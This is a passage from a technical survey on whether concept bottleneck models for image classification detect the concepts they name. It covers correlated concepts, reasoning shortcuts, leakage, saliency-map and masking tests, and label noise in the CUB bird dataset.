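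The model seems to have learned whichever shape was easier to recognise. Accuracy usually stayed high for the cone and the torus, and Heidemann and colleagues suggest that their distinctive features make them easier to learn. When neither shape was distinctive, as with the cube and sphere, accuracy fell for both.

Accuracy also fell on shapes outside the correlated pair. When cubes always appeared with toruses, accuracy on cylinders fell to 77%, although cylinders were uncorrelated with anything. Cubes and cylinders look alike, so the network may normally learn features that help detect both, but here it could predict cubes without them. Training a separate network for each concept brought accuracy on cylinders back up to about 98% but did not solve the problem for the correlated pair.

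Perfect correlation is an extreme case. When Heidemann and colleagues varied the correlation between the torus and the icosphere, accuracy on the torus stayed high throughout, while accuracy on the icosphere began to drop at a correlation of about 0.9. When each concept is present in half the images, the correlation is twice their rate of agreement minus one, so 0.9 corresponds to the 95% agreement in the belly example. With the full training set of 10,000 images, the network could usually learn the icosphere, the harder shape, from the roughly 5% of images that contained only one of the two shapes.

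With less training data, accuracy began to drop at lower correlations. One likely reason is that the network needs a certain number of images in which only one of the two shapes appears, not just a certain proportion. At a correlation of 0.88, a dataset of 10,000 images contains about 600 of these, and one of 2,000 contains about 120. The icosphere also seems to need more examples than the torus, even when the two shapes are uncorrelated.

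Heidemann and colleagues examined a model trained on half the data with a correlation of 0.89. The usual test, accuracy on test images with the same correlation, did not reveal a problem. Three other checks did: the gap between dependent and independent samples, the share of correct detections that disappeared when the researchers removed the shape from the scene, and how often the brightest point of a heatmap fell on the shape.

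They also tried giving more weight in training to images where only one of the two shapes was present. This raised accuracy on the icosphere from 93.4% to 97.0% at a correlation of 0.88, and from 71.9% to 80.6% at 0.94. Results for the cube, when correlated with the cone, were similar. The improvement was substantial, but neither shape regained the accuracy it had without correlation, and at a correlation of 1 there would be no such images to weight. Real datasets also have many correlated pairs at once, and an image that breaks the correlation for one pair may follow it for another.

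### Playing cards

Correlation between concepts may explain much of the failure. If so, predictors trained on varied combinations of concepts should use the right evidence. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, found that such predictors often do. They generated 10,000 images, each showing three playing cards, and trained CBMs to recognise the cards and then name the poker hand, with each of the 52 cards as a concept. In one version of the dataset, they drew the cards at random. In another, they chose cards to make each type of hand equally common, so some cards appeared together more often than others.

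They then used layer-wise relevance propagation, the heatmap method described earlier, to see which pixels supported each concept score. For most concepts in both versions, the correct card received 70 to 80% of the positive relevance that fell on the three cards, even though the CBMs were trained without the cards' locations. For an ordinary network trained without concept labels, the figure was 30 to 40%, about what one would expect if it did not distinguish between the cards.

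A third version imitated the class-level labels of CUB. It had only 11 cards and a single fixed combination for each type of hand. The two and the four of hearts, for example, appeared only in the straight flush and always together, so nothing in the training data distinguished them. Most concept scores in this version relied on the wrong cards. Two exceptions were the four of clubs and the four of spades, each of which appeared in two hands, with different other cards each time.

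Concept accuracy was highest, at 99.99%, with the fixed combinations, even though those models relied mostly on the wrong cards. It was 99.93% with random cards and 99.91% with the balanced hands.

Furby and colleagues conclude that two conditions are critical. Annotations must be accurate, so that a concept labelled as present is visible in the image, and concepts must appear in many different combinations. CUB often meets neither condition, while the fixed card combinations met only the first, since every labelled card was visible.

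Furby and colleagues' results on real images are less clear. They trained CBMs on CheXpert, a collection of more than 220,000 chest x-rays labelled with findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The findings vary from patient to patient, but software extracted the training labels from written reports, and they counted uncertain findings as present. Concept accuracy was only 75%. Even for the best-localised concept, less than 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the regions that radiologists had outlined.

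When Furby and colleagues kept only x-rays with one common combination of findings, the heatmaps for all the findings in an image became nearly identical. These models still put more relevance in the right place for some concepts, such as "lung opacity". Their explanation is that if a model uses one region for every concept, that region will be the right one for some concept. A good heatmap for a single concept is therefore weak evidence that the model detects it, unless the heatmaps for other concepts are different.

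The playing cards show that a CBM's architecture does not force it to use proxies. But cards are about as easy to detect as a concept can be, because each has its own printed symbols and can appear with any other. For many natural concepts, nobody can collect the missing combinations. For example, there may be no bird species with a yellow belly and a grey breast.

### When several meanings fit every label

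More training data of the same kind would not have helped with the two and four of hearts, because a predictor that confused the cards would still have matched every label. Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules, have studied a closely related problem. Their models often resemble a CBM that uses a fixed rule as its label predictor and is trained on final labels without concept labels.

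*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses handwritten digits to show how this can happen. A network reads two digits, and a fixed rule adds them up. The training set has two examples: an image of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and an image of a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. A network that reads every 4 as a 6 and every 5 as a 3 still gets 9 for the first example. There are 10 ways to read the first pair that add up to 9 and 6 ways to read the second that add up to 5, so 60 combined readings fit the data, and only the intended one reads every digit correctly.

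*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a concept predictor that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. Ordinary training does not favor the intended solution over a shortcut, because both have the same loss.

More varied examples sometimes help. An image of two 4s with the label 8 would force the network to read 4 correctly, and therefore 5 as well, leaving only 6 readings. In other tasks, even complete data is not enough. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light and every red light for a pedestrian still makes the right decision in every situation, because the rule treats the two the same.

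Such a model is harmless as long as people want only its decisions and the rule never changes. But its explanations are wrong even then, and reusing its concepts can be dangerous. If someone installs the same concept predictor in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

A few concept labels can remove this ambiguity. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives the example of two images of digits from 1 to 9 that add up to 10. Nine ordered pairs have that sum, but one labelled image of each digit shows the model what that digit looks like, so only one pair matches the two images.

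Most CBMs have concept labels, so they are much less prone to this problem. But labels specify only the answer a model should give on each training image. If spheres and toruses always appear together, "there is a sphere" and "there is a torus" have identical labels, so the labels cannot determine which shape the predictor should detect. Collecting more images with the same correlation cannot resolve which visible feature a score tracks.

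### When can data identify the intended concepts?

In an ordinary CBM, the label predictor is also learned, so both stages can be wrong in ways that cancel out. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025). In their main example, a model has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contains even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs, but no even–odd pairs.

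A model could learn to read each digit only as 0 (even) or 1 (odd) and subtract the second from the first. This gives the right label for every training pair, but for an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1, which isn't a valid label. When the digits run from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts if the label rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model learns it.

They also prove that the training data identifies the intended concepts if four conditions hold:

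- The input determines the true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the label.
- The label predictor gains nothing by hedging: spreading probability over two concept combinations that imply different labels never makes it more confident than it would be with the better of the two.
- There are no deterministic joint shortcuts: the only combinations of a concept mapping and a label rule that fit all the training data are the intended one and trivial relabellings of it.

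Under these conditions, every model that fits the data as well as possible learns the intended concepts, except for changes such as a different order or swapped "present" and "absent" values. Its label predictor reverses these changes.

The first two conditions are hard to meet with photographs. A bird whose wings are out of view violates the first, and an incomplete concept set violates the second. Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge in the published version that relaxing these assumptions is technically difficult. They add that a model without shortcuts may still fail on unfamiliar data.

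Their experiments fit the theory. They trained several kinds of model without concept labels, then matched the learned concepts to the true ones as favourably as possible. When the task was to predict the sum of two digits, which provably has no shortcuts if the training data is complete, a CBM reached an F1 of 0.98 on labels and 0.99 on concepts. When the task was only to say whether the sum was odd, its F1 was 0.90 on labels but 0.09 on concepts. Even a model given the correct rule in advance scored 0.99 on labels but only 0.43 on concepts. On a task with 3D objects, the CBM scored 0.99 on labels and 0.19 on concepts.

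They also trained a CBM on the digit pairs with the even–odd combination missing. It scored 0.99 on familiar pairs but 0.01 on the missing ones, where it was almost always wrong, like the belly predictor on birds whose belly and breast differ. Labelling every concept raised the score on the missing pairs only to 0.40, because the concept labels taught the model to read digits but not what to do with a combination it had never seen. Also training the label predictor on the true concepts and their labels raised that score to 0.97.

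Bortolotti and colleagues tested three methods that need no extra labels: making the model reconstruct the image from its concepts, spreading its predictions evenly over the possible concept values, and contrastive learning, which trains a model to treat altered copies of an image alike. None improved the match with the true concepts, although contrastive learning did stop the model from merging different digits into one.

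Most of these results are about models without concept labels, so the concept F1 of 0.09 does not apply to ordinary CBMs. Bortolotti and colleagues state that labelling all the concepts provably prevents a mismatch between learned and true concepts. This guarantee presumably covers only the combinations of concepts in the training data. Heidemann and colleagues labelled every shape in every image, but their network still got spheres wrong more than half the time once spheres and toruses appeared separately.

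The weight given to the concept labels also matters. In the coloured-shapes experiment of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, cutting this weight from 1 to 0.01 lowered agreement with the concept labels from 98.5% to 51.6%, about the level of guessing. They think each training run assigned the meanings to the concepts in its own order, much as in a reasoning shortcut. This failure lowers concept accuracy, so it is easy to spot, unlike a proxy that correlates well with its concept.

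### Proxy use and leakage are different faults

Proxy use and leakage are different faults, and a model can have either without the other. Proxy use concerns the source of a concept score, while leakage concerns the extra information the score contains. People often discuss them together because both mean that the score is not quite what its name suggests.

A predictor can use a proxy without leakage. For example, if spheres and toruses always appear together in the training images, a predictor can score "sphere" by detecting toruses and outputting exactly 1 or 0. On images like those in training, this score always equals the true value, so it cannot carry any information about the label or the other concepts beyond what the true value carries, even though the predictor does not detect spheres.

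The four of clubs in Furby and colleagues' third dataset is a likely case of leakage without proxy use. Its heatmaps highlighted the right card, so the predictor seems to have detected it. But a small network given only the predictor's score for this card could accurately predict whether the six and nine of diamonds were in the picture, even though the true value of "four of clubs" did not reveal this. As in the handwritten-digit experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues, small differences between the graded scores carried the extra information.

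Raman and colleagues found that concept scores can be sensitive to irrelevant parts of the image even when they reveal little about other concepts. They compared models that differed widely in this sensitivity, and two standard measures of how much the scores reveal about other concepts were low for all the models and hardly varied. They also tried adding a direct connection from the input to the label, which earlier researchers had used to reduce leakage, but this did not make the concept scores less sensitive to irrelevant features.

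Leakage and proxies therefore have different remedies. Rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 removes the small differences that carry leaked information, but the belly predictor would still detect the colour of the breast. Independent training keeps the label predictor from learning to use leaked information, but it produces the same concept predictor as sequential training, with the same proxies. More varied combinations of concepts make proxies less accurate, so the model is less likely to learn them, but a graded score can still carry extra information.

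## Do concept scores depend on the part of the image they name?

Most CUB concepts name a part of the bird, and the dataset records where 15 parts are in each photograph. Researchers can therefore check whether the score for "red belly" depends on the belly. Some have drawn maps of the pixels that influence a score. Others have altered the pixels and measured how the score changed, which is usually better evidence.

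### Saliency maps of bird concepts

Saliency maps are heatmaps like those that layer-wise relevance propagation produced for the horse photographs. Margeloiu and colleagues used three other methods to make saliency maps for the concept scores of CBMs trained on CUB, some jointly and some independently. They chose training images on which both the joint and the independent models had predicted the concept correctly.

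The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. All three mapping methods missed the leg for "leg color", and the maps for "bill shape" also highlighted areas outside the bill. The independent models had the same fault as the joint ones, so the label loss in joint training cannot be the only cause.

Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that the concepts do not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. However, they show saliency maps for only a few concepts and suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept models.

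One reason for doubt is the way their main method, Integrated Gradients, works. It starts from a baseline image b, in this case random noise, and changes it in small steps into the photograph x. At each step it measures how strongly the score g would respond to a small change in each pixel, which is the gradient. It then averages the gradients and multiplies the result by the difference between the photograph and the baseline:

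map(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · average of ∂g/∂xᵢ along the path from b to x

Because of this multiplication, the map depends on the photograph as well as the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested how much this matters by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrawing the maps. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values changed almost at once. The maps did not change at all with Guided Grad-CAM, which Furby and colleagues used to map concepts on chest x-rays. A "wing pattern" map that covers the whole bird may therefore reflect the bird's outline more than anything the predictor has learned.

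Plain gradients passed these checks, and the plain-gradient maps of Margeloiu and colleagues also missed the leg, so their result doesn't depend on Integrated Gradients alone. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) question the checks in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, arguing that some of the failures may be artefacts of the tasks the 2018 paper used to test the methods.

Integrated Gradients can also assign zero to a feature that affects the score. Its values for all pixels add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, g(x) − g(b), a property called completeness. Suppose a model has only one input feature and its score is 0.7 both at x and at the baseline. The feature's value on the map must then be zero, as it would be for a model that ignores the feature, even if a slight change to the feature would lower the score to 0.1.

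Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear. Here, "linear" means that a feature gets the value it would have on its own if it doesn't interact with the others. Someone who sees only the map from such a method cannot be sure of judging better than chance whether a model is sensitive to a feature. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that most maps are wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and recording the model's output.

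In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained some models to rely on an artificial cue, such as a hospital tag on x-rays of hands, and confirmed that others did not rely on it. Saliency maps also sometimes suggested that a model used the cue when it did not. In a user study, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Saliency maps did not reliably help these participants detect its dependence on a cue, even when they knew what cues to look for.

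A map that looks wrong can still be accurate. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (a 2026 paper) points out that users may reject a map that correctly highlights a shortcut, because they expected to see something else. If a map misses the leg, the predictor may be ignoring the leg, or it may be using the leg and the map fails to show it. The map alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Does the map peak near the right part?

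Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a score instead of inspecting individual maps. They cropped the CUB photographs to the bird, resized them, and drew a map for each concept that refers to a part. They then centred a box of 90 by 90 pixels on the highest point of the map and checked whether it contained the annotated part. For each concept, they calculated how often the box contained the part among images showing the concept. The keypoint score is the average of these rates over concepts.

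In one example, a bird has a grey forehead, but the map highlighted its underside. Removing the head from the picture lowered the predicted probability of a grey forehead only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

The table gives their results for CBMs built on eight image networks. A hard CBM passes only zeros and ones to the label predictor.

| Network | Keypoint score, ordinary CBM | Keypoint score, hard CBM | Species accuracy, ordinary CBM |
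|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 22.6% | 26.4% | 77.2% |
| ResNet34 | 21.1% | 25.2% | 79.1% |
| ResNet152 | 18.9% | 20.6% | 79.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 24.6% | 28.1% | 78.8% |
| DenseNet161 | 26.2% | 20.7% | 80.4% |
| DeiT-Ti | 13.7% | 15.8% | 78.3% |
| DeiT-S | 12.4% | 12.9% | 79.6% |
| Swin-S | 11.7% | 10.4% | 81.5% |

These scores are very low. If the images are 224 pixels square, the usual input size for these networks, the box covers 16% of the image, so a randomly placed box would contain a given point up to 16% of the time. Ordinary CBMs built on the last three networks, which are transformers, did no better than that. Swin-S, which named species most accurately, had the lowest keypoint score. Hard CBMs averaged 20.0%, against 18.9% for ordinary ones, which fits the view that removing leakage does little to reduce reliance on proxies.

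The result still depends on the maps, which Huang and colleagues made with Grad-CAM++. A late layer of an image network contains many feature maps, coarse grids that show where a pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM and most of its variants give each feature map a single weight, based on how strongly the output responds to it, and add up the weighted maps.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, show how this can mislead. They trained a network on ordinary photographs with some of its weights permanently set to zero, so that the bottom 24% of the image could not affect its output. The correct label was still among its top five predictions 87.0% of the time. Maps of this kind highlighted objects in the bottom strip anyway, because a feature map that matters at the top of the image gets the same weight everywhere. Grad-CAM++ has the same flaw.

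The flaw may matter less for the keypoint scores, because the ordinary CBM in this benchmark averages each feature map over all positions before it predicts the concepts, so every position does have the same weight. A more serious problem is that each position in a late layer can contain information from most of the photograph, so the position of a peak does not prove whether the information came from the belly. Transformers exchange information between distant positions, which may partly explain their low scores.

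Huang and colleagues also built a CBM that predicts concepts from specific regions, and it scored between 42.4% and 70.5%. Some of the improvement may come from using the new model's own internal maps instead of Grad-CAM++. But when they blacked out the part each concept refers to, the new model's concept accuracy fell significantly, as you would expect if it had been using those parts.

### Local regions and three ways to test them

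Blacking out a part of the image tests directly, without a map, whether a concept's score depends on that part. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) also distinguishes direct tests from map-based measures, and it supplements its map-based measures with a deletion test, which removes a concept's region and records the change in the concept's score.

Raman and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of this kind. They define a concept's local region, Lⱼ(x), as a smallest set of pixels in image x from which one can fully predict concept j. For tail colour, this is roughly the tail. A predictor respects locality if it uses only this region. If a concept has no particular location, its region is the whole image, so every predictor respects locality. The paper does not focus on these concepts. Locality is stricter than detection, which allows a predictor to use some context.

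Raman and colleagues measure locality in three ways:

- Adversarial change: the most that anyone can change concept j's score by altering pixels outside its region. The measure is the average over concepts of max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|, where x′ can be any image that equals x inside Lⱼ(x).
- Same-concept change: the largest difference between the score for x and the score for another image with the same true value of concept j. The formula is the same, but x′ must come from the dataset and have c′ⱼ = cⱼ.
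- Masking change: the average of |gⱼ(masked x) − gⱼ(x)| after covering a region with a single colour. A relevant mask covers Lⱼ(x). An irrelevant mask covers the region of another concept that does not overlap it.

If a predictor respects locality, its predictions should change a lot when the relevant region is masked and very little when other regions are. The paper calls the adversarial measure "locality leakage" and the same-concept measure "locality intervention", but neither involves leakage or concept interventions in the usual sense.

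### A fragile predictor can still use the right evidence

For the adversarial test, Raman and colleagues generated pictures with one, two, four or eight positions, each containing a triangle or a square. A typical concept is "the left shape is a square". The shape in one position can't be predicted from the shapes in the others, so the data contains no proxy for a model to learn.

In one experiment, convolutional networks with three to seven layers all reached perfect concept accuracy. A computer then searched for the most harmful changes outside the part of the image a concept names. These changes still moved the concept scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the seven-layer networks. Even when the search penalised large changes, it could find slightly altered images that moved a score by nearly 1.

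Deeper convolutional networks were more fragile, even when Raman and colleagues held constant the number of parameters or the area of the image that can affect a single unit. But in multilayer perceptrons, a simpler kind of network, the measure usually rose with extra width and not with extra depth, though results varied widely between runs. In the convolutional networks, neither weight decay nor training on adversarial examples reduced the measure below 0.6 without lowering accuracy.

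Raman and colleagues show that concept models can fail to respect locality, as they define it, even when the data has no shortcuts. Such a failure doesn't mean that the predictors use proxies. The seven-layer CBM had the maximum adversarial value, 1.000, yet it responded to masks almost perfectly. Covering a concept's own shape changed that concept's score by 0.500 on average, and covering another shape changed it by 0.052.

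One would expect a change of 0.500 from a predictor that relies entirely on the right shape. Once the shape is covered, squares and triangles look the same, so the predictor must give both the same score for "square", m. If it gave squares a score of 1 and triangles a score of 0 before, the score changes by 1 − m for squares and by m for triangles. If the shapes are equally common, the average change is 0.5 for any m.

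A predictor can be fragile and still use the right evidence. Suppose the score depends on a weighted sum in which the concept's own shape contributes +5 or −5, and each of 10,000 background pixels has a value of +1 or −1 and a weight of 0.01. In a random background, the pixels' contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of about +1 or −1, which is too small to change the answer. An attacker who sets every background pixel to its most harmful value can shift the sum by as much as 100. This matters if the model has to withstand attacks, but on ordinary images the predictor still detects the shape.

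The two tests can rank models in opposite orders. On the same shapes, a CEM had an adversarial value of 0.724, lower than the ordinary CBM's, but its scores changed by 0.380 when the right shape was covered and by 0.355 when another shape was covered. A probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors, had an adversarial value of 0.635, and its scores changed by 0.384 and 0.329 respectively. Raman and colleagues recommend both designs, but the ordinary CBM did clearly better on the masking test.

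### Comparing images that share a concept value

Adversarial images may look unlike any image a model will be given in use, whereas the same-concept measure uses only images from the dataset. Raman and colleagues used this measure to study how the variety of the training data affects locality. They trained models on between 25% and 100% of the available concept combinations in three datasets: the eight-shape pictures, CUB, and COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. For COCO, each concept was the presence of one of ten kinds of object.

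Including more concept combinations reduced the measure on all three datasets. With half of the combinations, it fell to 0.06 on the shapes and 0.14 on CUB and COCO. This fits the playing-card results and the paper's theorem about predicting one concept from others. But adding combinations also added images, so the extra data may explain part of the improvement.

The formula for this measure does not include the local region, so high and low values are both hard to interpret. A high value may come from an ordinary mistake, such as misjudging the colour of a badly lit belly, while a low value may come from a proxy that matches the concept throughout the dataset. For example, with CUB's class-level labels, a predictor that recognised every species and looked up that species' concepts would get a perfect score of zero.

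### Covering the relevant part

The masking test does depend on where the evidence is in the image. For CUB, Raman and colleagues blacked out a disc around each part, except for pixels closer to another part. For COCO, they blacked out the annotated box around each object. The table shows the average change in concept scores.

| Dataset and model | Relevant region covered | Irrelevant region covered |
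|---|---|---|
| CUB, ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB, probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO, ordinary CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO, probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The average change of 0.113 for the ordinary CBM on CUB is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because the average includes absent concepts, whose scores should stay near zero when the part disappears. If a tenth of the concepts are present, even a perfect detector that scores a concept as absent whenever it cannot find the part would have an average change of only 0.1. The problem is the 0.107, which should have been close to zero.

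On COCO, covering the object a concept names had about one and a half times the effect of covering another object, so those scores seem to depend partly on the region they name. Objects such as bowls and spoons can appear without each other, which probably makes them easier to learn separately than the parts of a bird.

The concept scores of the CEM and the probabilistic CBM barely changed under any mask on CUB. A tail score that barely changes when the tail is masked can't depend much on the tail. Saralajew and colleagues found the same insensitivity in CEMs when they blurred parts of the bird and compared the effect with that of random masks.

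The ordinary CBM in these tests identified 67.1% of the species correctly, compared with about 80% for the joint model in the 2020 experiments. A better-trained model might respond differently.

### Masked images are unlike the training data

Blacking out part of an image can change a model's prediction for reasons unrelated to what was covered. Jain, Salman and colleagues call this missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), they blacked out patches of photographs and recorded the predictions of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. It increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", and its predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first. With a quarter of the image covered, its predictions were largely unrelated to the original picture.

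Medical models have the same problem. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a brain-scan classifier that switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when irrelevant areas were covered and the tumour was left visible.

Missingness bias could therefore account for some of the 0.107 on CUB. It could also hide an effect, since a black patch over a wing might look like a black wing. Raman and colleagues repeated the test with patches of average colour and again found no clear difference between relevant and irrelevant masks. Covering the belly, for example, changed the scores for the back by 0.10. The result is therefore not specific to black patches, but patches of average colour are unfamiliar to the model too.

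Other methods reduce the bias from removing a region. A vision transformer divides the image into pieces called tokens, and Jain and colleagues avoided most of the bias by leaving out the tokens for the missing area. Training a convolutional network on partly covered images also helped. Sridhar and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. It leaves the model unchanged and fits a linear correction that makes the model's outputs on covered images match those on the originals. In a test of concepts, however, a correction fitted on images with the concept's own part covered could restore a score that should have fallen.

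Missingness bias is a less likely explanation when a score stays the same. Raman and colleagues took predictions of tail colour and tail shape with at least 75% confidence and covered the tail with larger and larger discs, even where these also hid neighbouring parts. The scores changed more as the discs grew, but even discs with a radius of 30% of the image's width did not lower the predictors' confidence much, evidently because the rest of the bird was enough to support the predictions.

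This result has two possible explanations. The predictor may not use the tail even when it is visible, or it may use a visible tail and infer a hidden one from the rest of the bird, which is a legitimate use of context. Covering the tail cannot distinguish between these explanations because it only removes evidence. An experimenter has to supply contrary evidence, for instance by repainting a white tail black and checking whether the score for "white tail" falls.

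### What a pass or a fail establishes

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map or keypoint score | The score may use the named part, if the map is accurate. | The score uses another region, or the map is inaccurate. |
| Adversarial change | The search found no way to change the score much from outside the region. A predictor that ignores the image also passes. | Someone can manipulate the score from outside the region. It may still use the right evidence on ordinary images. |
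| Same-concept change | The score is consistent across the dataset. A proxy that always matches the concept there also passes. | The score varies among images with the same concept value, because of other features or ordinary mistakes. |
| Relevant and irrelevant masks | The score depends on the named part much more than on the other parts covered. | If both changes are small, the rest of the image is enough to support the score. If both are large, the cause may be a proxy or missingness bias. |

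A predictor can pass the masking test clearly without detecting the named concept, because a proxy can lie inside the right region. If every red belly in the data is also spotted, a predictor for "red belly" may respond to the spots instead of the colour. Covering the belly removes both, so the score would fall whichever one the predictor used. Finding out which it used would require painting out the spots while leaving the belly red.

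## Where does high accuracy on the standard bird benchmark come from?

Masking tests compare the score for one concept with one part of the image. Saralajew and colleagues instead estimate how accurate a model would be on CUB if it used only the concepts people recorded in each photograph, then look for the source of any accuracy above that level.

### Two sets of labels for the same photographs

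CUB's class-level labels agree with its instance-level labels, the original annotations of each photograph, on about 82% of image–concept pairs. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) independently found 82.5%. Agreement is much lower for features that the class-level labels mark as present. On 17 attributes examined in *SUB*, the annotator confirmed only 57.5% of these features.

A concept predictor that reproduced every instance-level annotation would therefore score about 82% against the class-level labels. The CBM and the CEM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on class-level labels scored about 95% against those labels but only 81% against the instance-level labels.

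Hidden body parts account for some of the disagreement. The user study in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used only photographs in which every relevant part was visible, because participants could not have checked the labels for hidden parts. But hidden parts can't be the main cause. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the annotations marked "definitely", about 55% of the total, agreement rose only to 84%. In about 65% of the disagreements, the annotator had seen a feature that was labelled absent for the class. Some of these are probably real differences within a species, such as female plumage that the majority vote overruled.

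Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species, but this is too strong because the instance-level labels contain mistakes. If every class-level label were true of every photograph and the annotators were wrong 18% of the time, the two sets of labels would also agree 82% of the time, and a perfect detector would score 100% against the class-level labels. Keeping only the confident annotations does not rule this out, because an annotator who mistakenly calls a rufous belly red may be certain of it.

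Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 people to annotate two CUB photographs each, giving a probability for every option they thought plausible. They found genuine errors, and some people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They consider averages over a species much less noisy than these individual answers, but "not definitive ground truth". Saralajew and colleagues also mention annotation noise as one source of the disagreement. A perfect detector would probably score somewhat more than 82% against the class-level labels, but nobody knows how much more.

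The CBM and CEM trained on instance-level labels agreed with 80% of those labels in the test set and with 84% of the class-level labels, which they had never seen. This could be because training averages out the mistakes of individual annotators or because the models learned to recognise species, so the result does not establish where the accuracy comes from. Despite the 80% agreement with instance-level labels, the AUC was only 0.64 for the CBM and 0.67 for the CEM, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

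### Perfect concept accuracy from a lookup table

A model can match every class-level label without detecting any concept. It can recognise the species, perhaps from the head, posture or habitat, and copy that species' row from a table of 200 species and 112 concepts.

A model that predicts the species and then looks up its concept labels can have high concept accuracy even when it often mistakes the species, because similar species share most of their labels. The joint model of Koh and colleagues had a species error of 19.9% and a concept error of 3.1%. A lookup model with the same species error would have the same concept error if the species it confused differed, on average, on about 17 of the 112 labels (0.199 × 17.4 / 112 ≈ 0.031). Those 17 labels correspond to only eight or nine features, since changing a black bill to a grey one changes two labels. These error rates are therefore compatible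 with a model that detects no concepts.

Saralajew and colleagues rounded a concept embedding model's scores for each photograph and found the closest row in the table that lists each species' concepts. The scores differed from that row on only 4 of the 112 concepts on average, and the row belonged to the right species 70.5% of the time. By comparison, an annotator's record of a photograph differs from the row for its species on about 20 concepts. But a model that accurately detected typical features would also produce scores close to the table, so this result does not prove that the model recognizes the species and looks up its concepts.

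Birds that lack a typical feature of their species are a better test. Bader and colleagues generated images of such birds, including a blue jay with a yellow crown. CBMs with about 97% concept accuracy on CUB detected the substituted features only 34 to 41% of the time, and one gave the altered jay exactly the same concept labels as an ordinary blue jay. Generated images may differ from photographs in other ways, but people identified the new features 94% of the time.

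### How well do the recorded concepts identify a species?

Saralajew and colleagues tested how well the concepts predict the species by training classifiers on the instance-level annotations, without the photographs. Each classifier took 112 yes-or-no values and chose one of 200 species. The best of the three kinds they tried, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

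They excluded the class-level labels because a model could solve the task by looking up which species has each set of labels. In experiments by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, label predictors given the true concept labels, evidently the class-level ones, named the species correctly 98 to 99.5% of the time. The same 112 concepts therefore identify the species about 37% of the time when the labels describe the photograph, and nearly always when they describe the species.

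CBMs often exceed 70% species accuracy on CUB. This does not prove that they use something other than the concepts, because 37.5% is not a ceiling on the accuracy that concepts alone allow. The annotations are noisy, and noise can lower accuracy considerably. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), corrupting 10% of the labels on CUB lowered species accuracy by 16.6%, and corrupting only the concept labels lowered it almost as much as corrupting both the concept and species labels. A photograph also shows shades and proportions that a yes-or-no label leaves out. Saralajew and colleagues therefore call 37.5% the centre of a "reference band" with fuzzy edges.

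Accuracy above the band isn't always a fault either, since a model may need leakage when its concept set is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) tested CBMs on CUB with different numbers of concepts and found that missing concepts did more harm to models that limit leakage, such as independently trained ones, than to other models. This is a good reason to let a model use extra information about the species, but it doesn't justify a "white tail" score that depends on the bird's head, because a person reading that score expects it to describe the tail.

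### Is the extra information in the displayed scores?

Information beyond the recorded concepts can reach the label predictor in two ways: through the concept scores or through a bypass. To tell these apart, Saralajew and colleagues froze each trained model and fitted a linear probe that predicted the species from the displayed scores alone. They define the bypass gap as

bypass gap = the model's own species accuracy − the probe's species accuracy

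A large gap suggests that the model uses information that a person reading the scores cannot see.

| Model | Concept labels | Own species accuracy | Probe on scores | Bypass gap (points) | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 | 68.5% |
| CEM | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 | 69.5% |
| CBM | Instance-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 | 52.1% |
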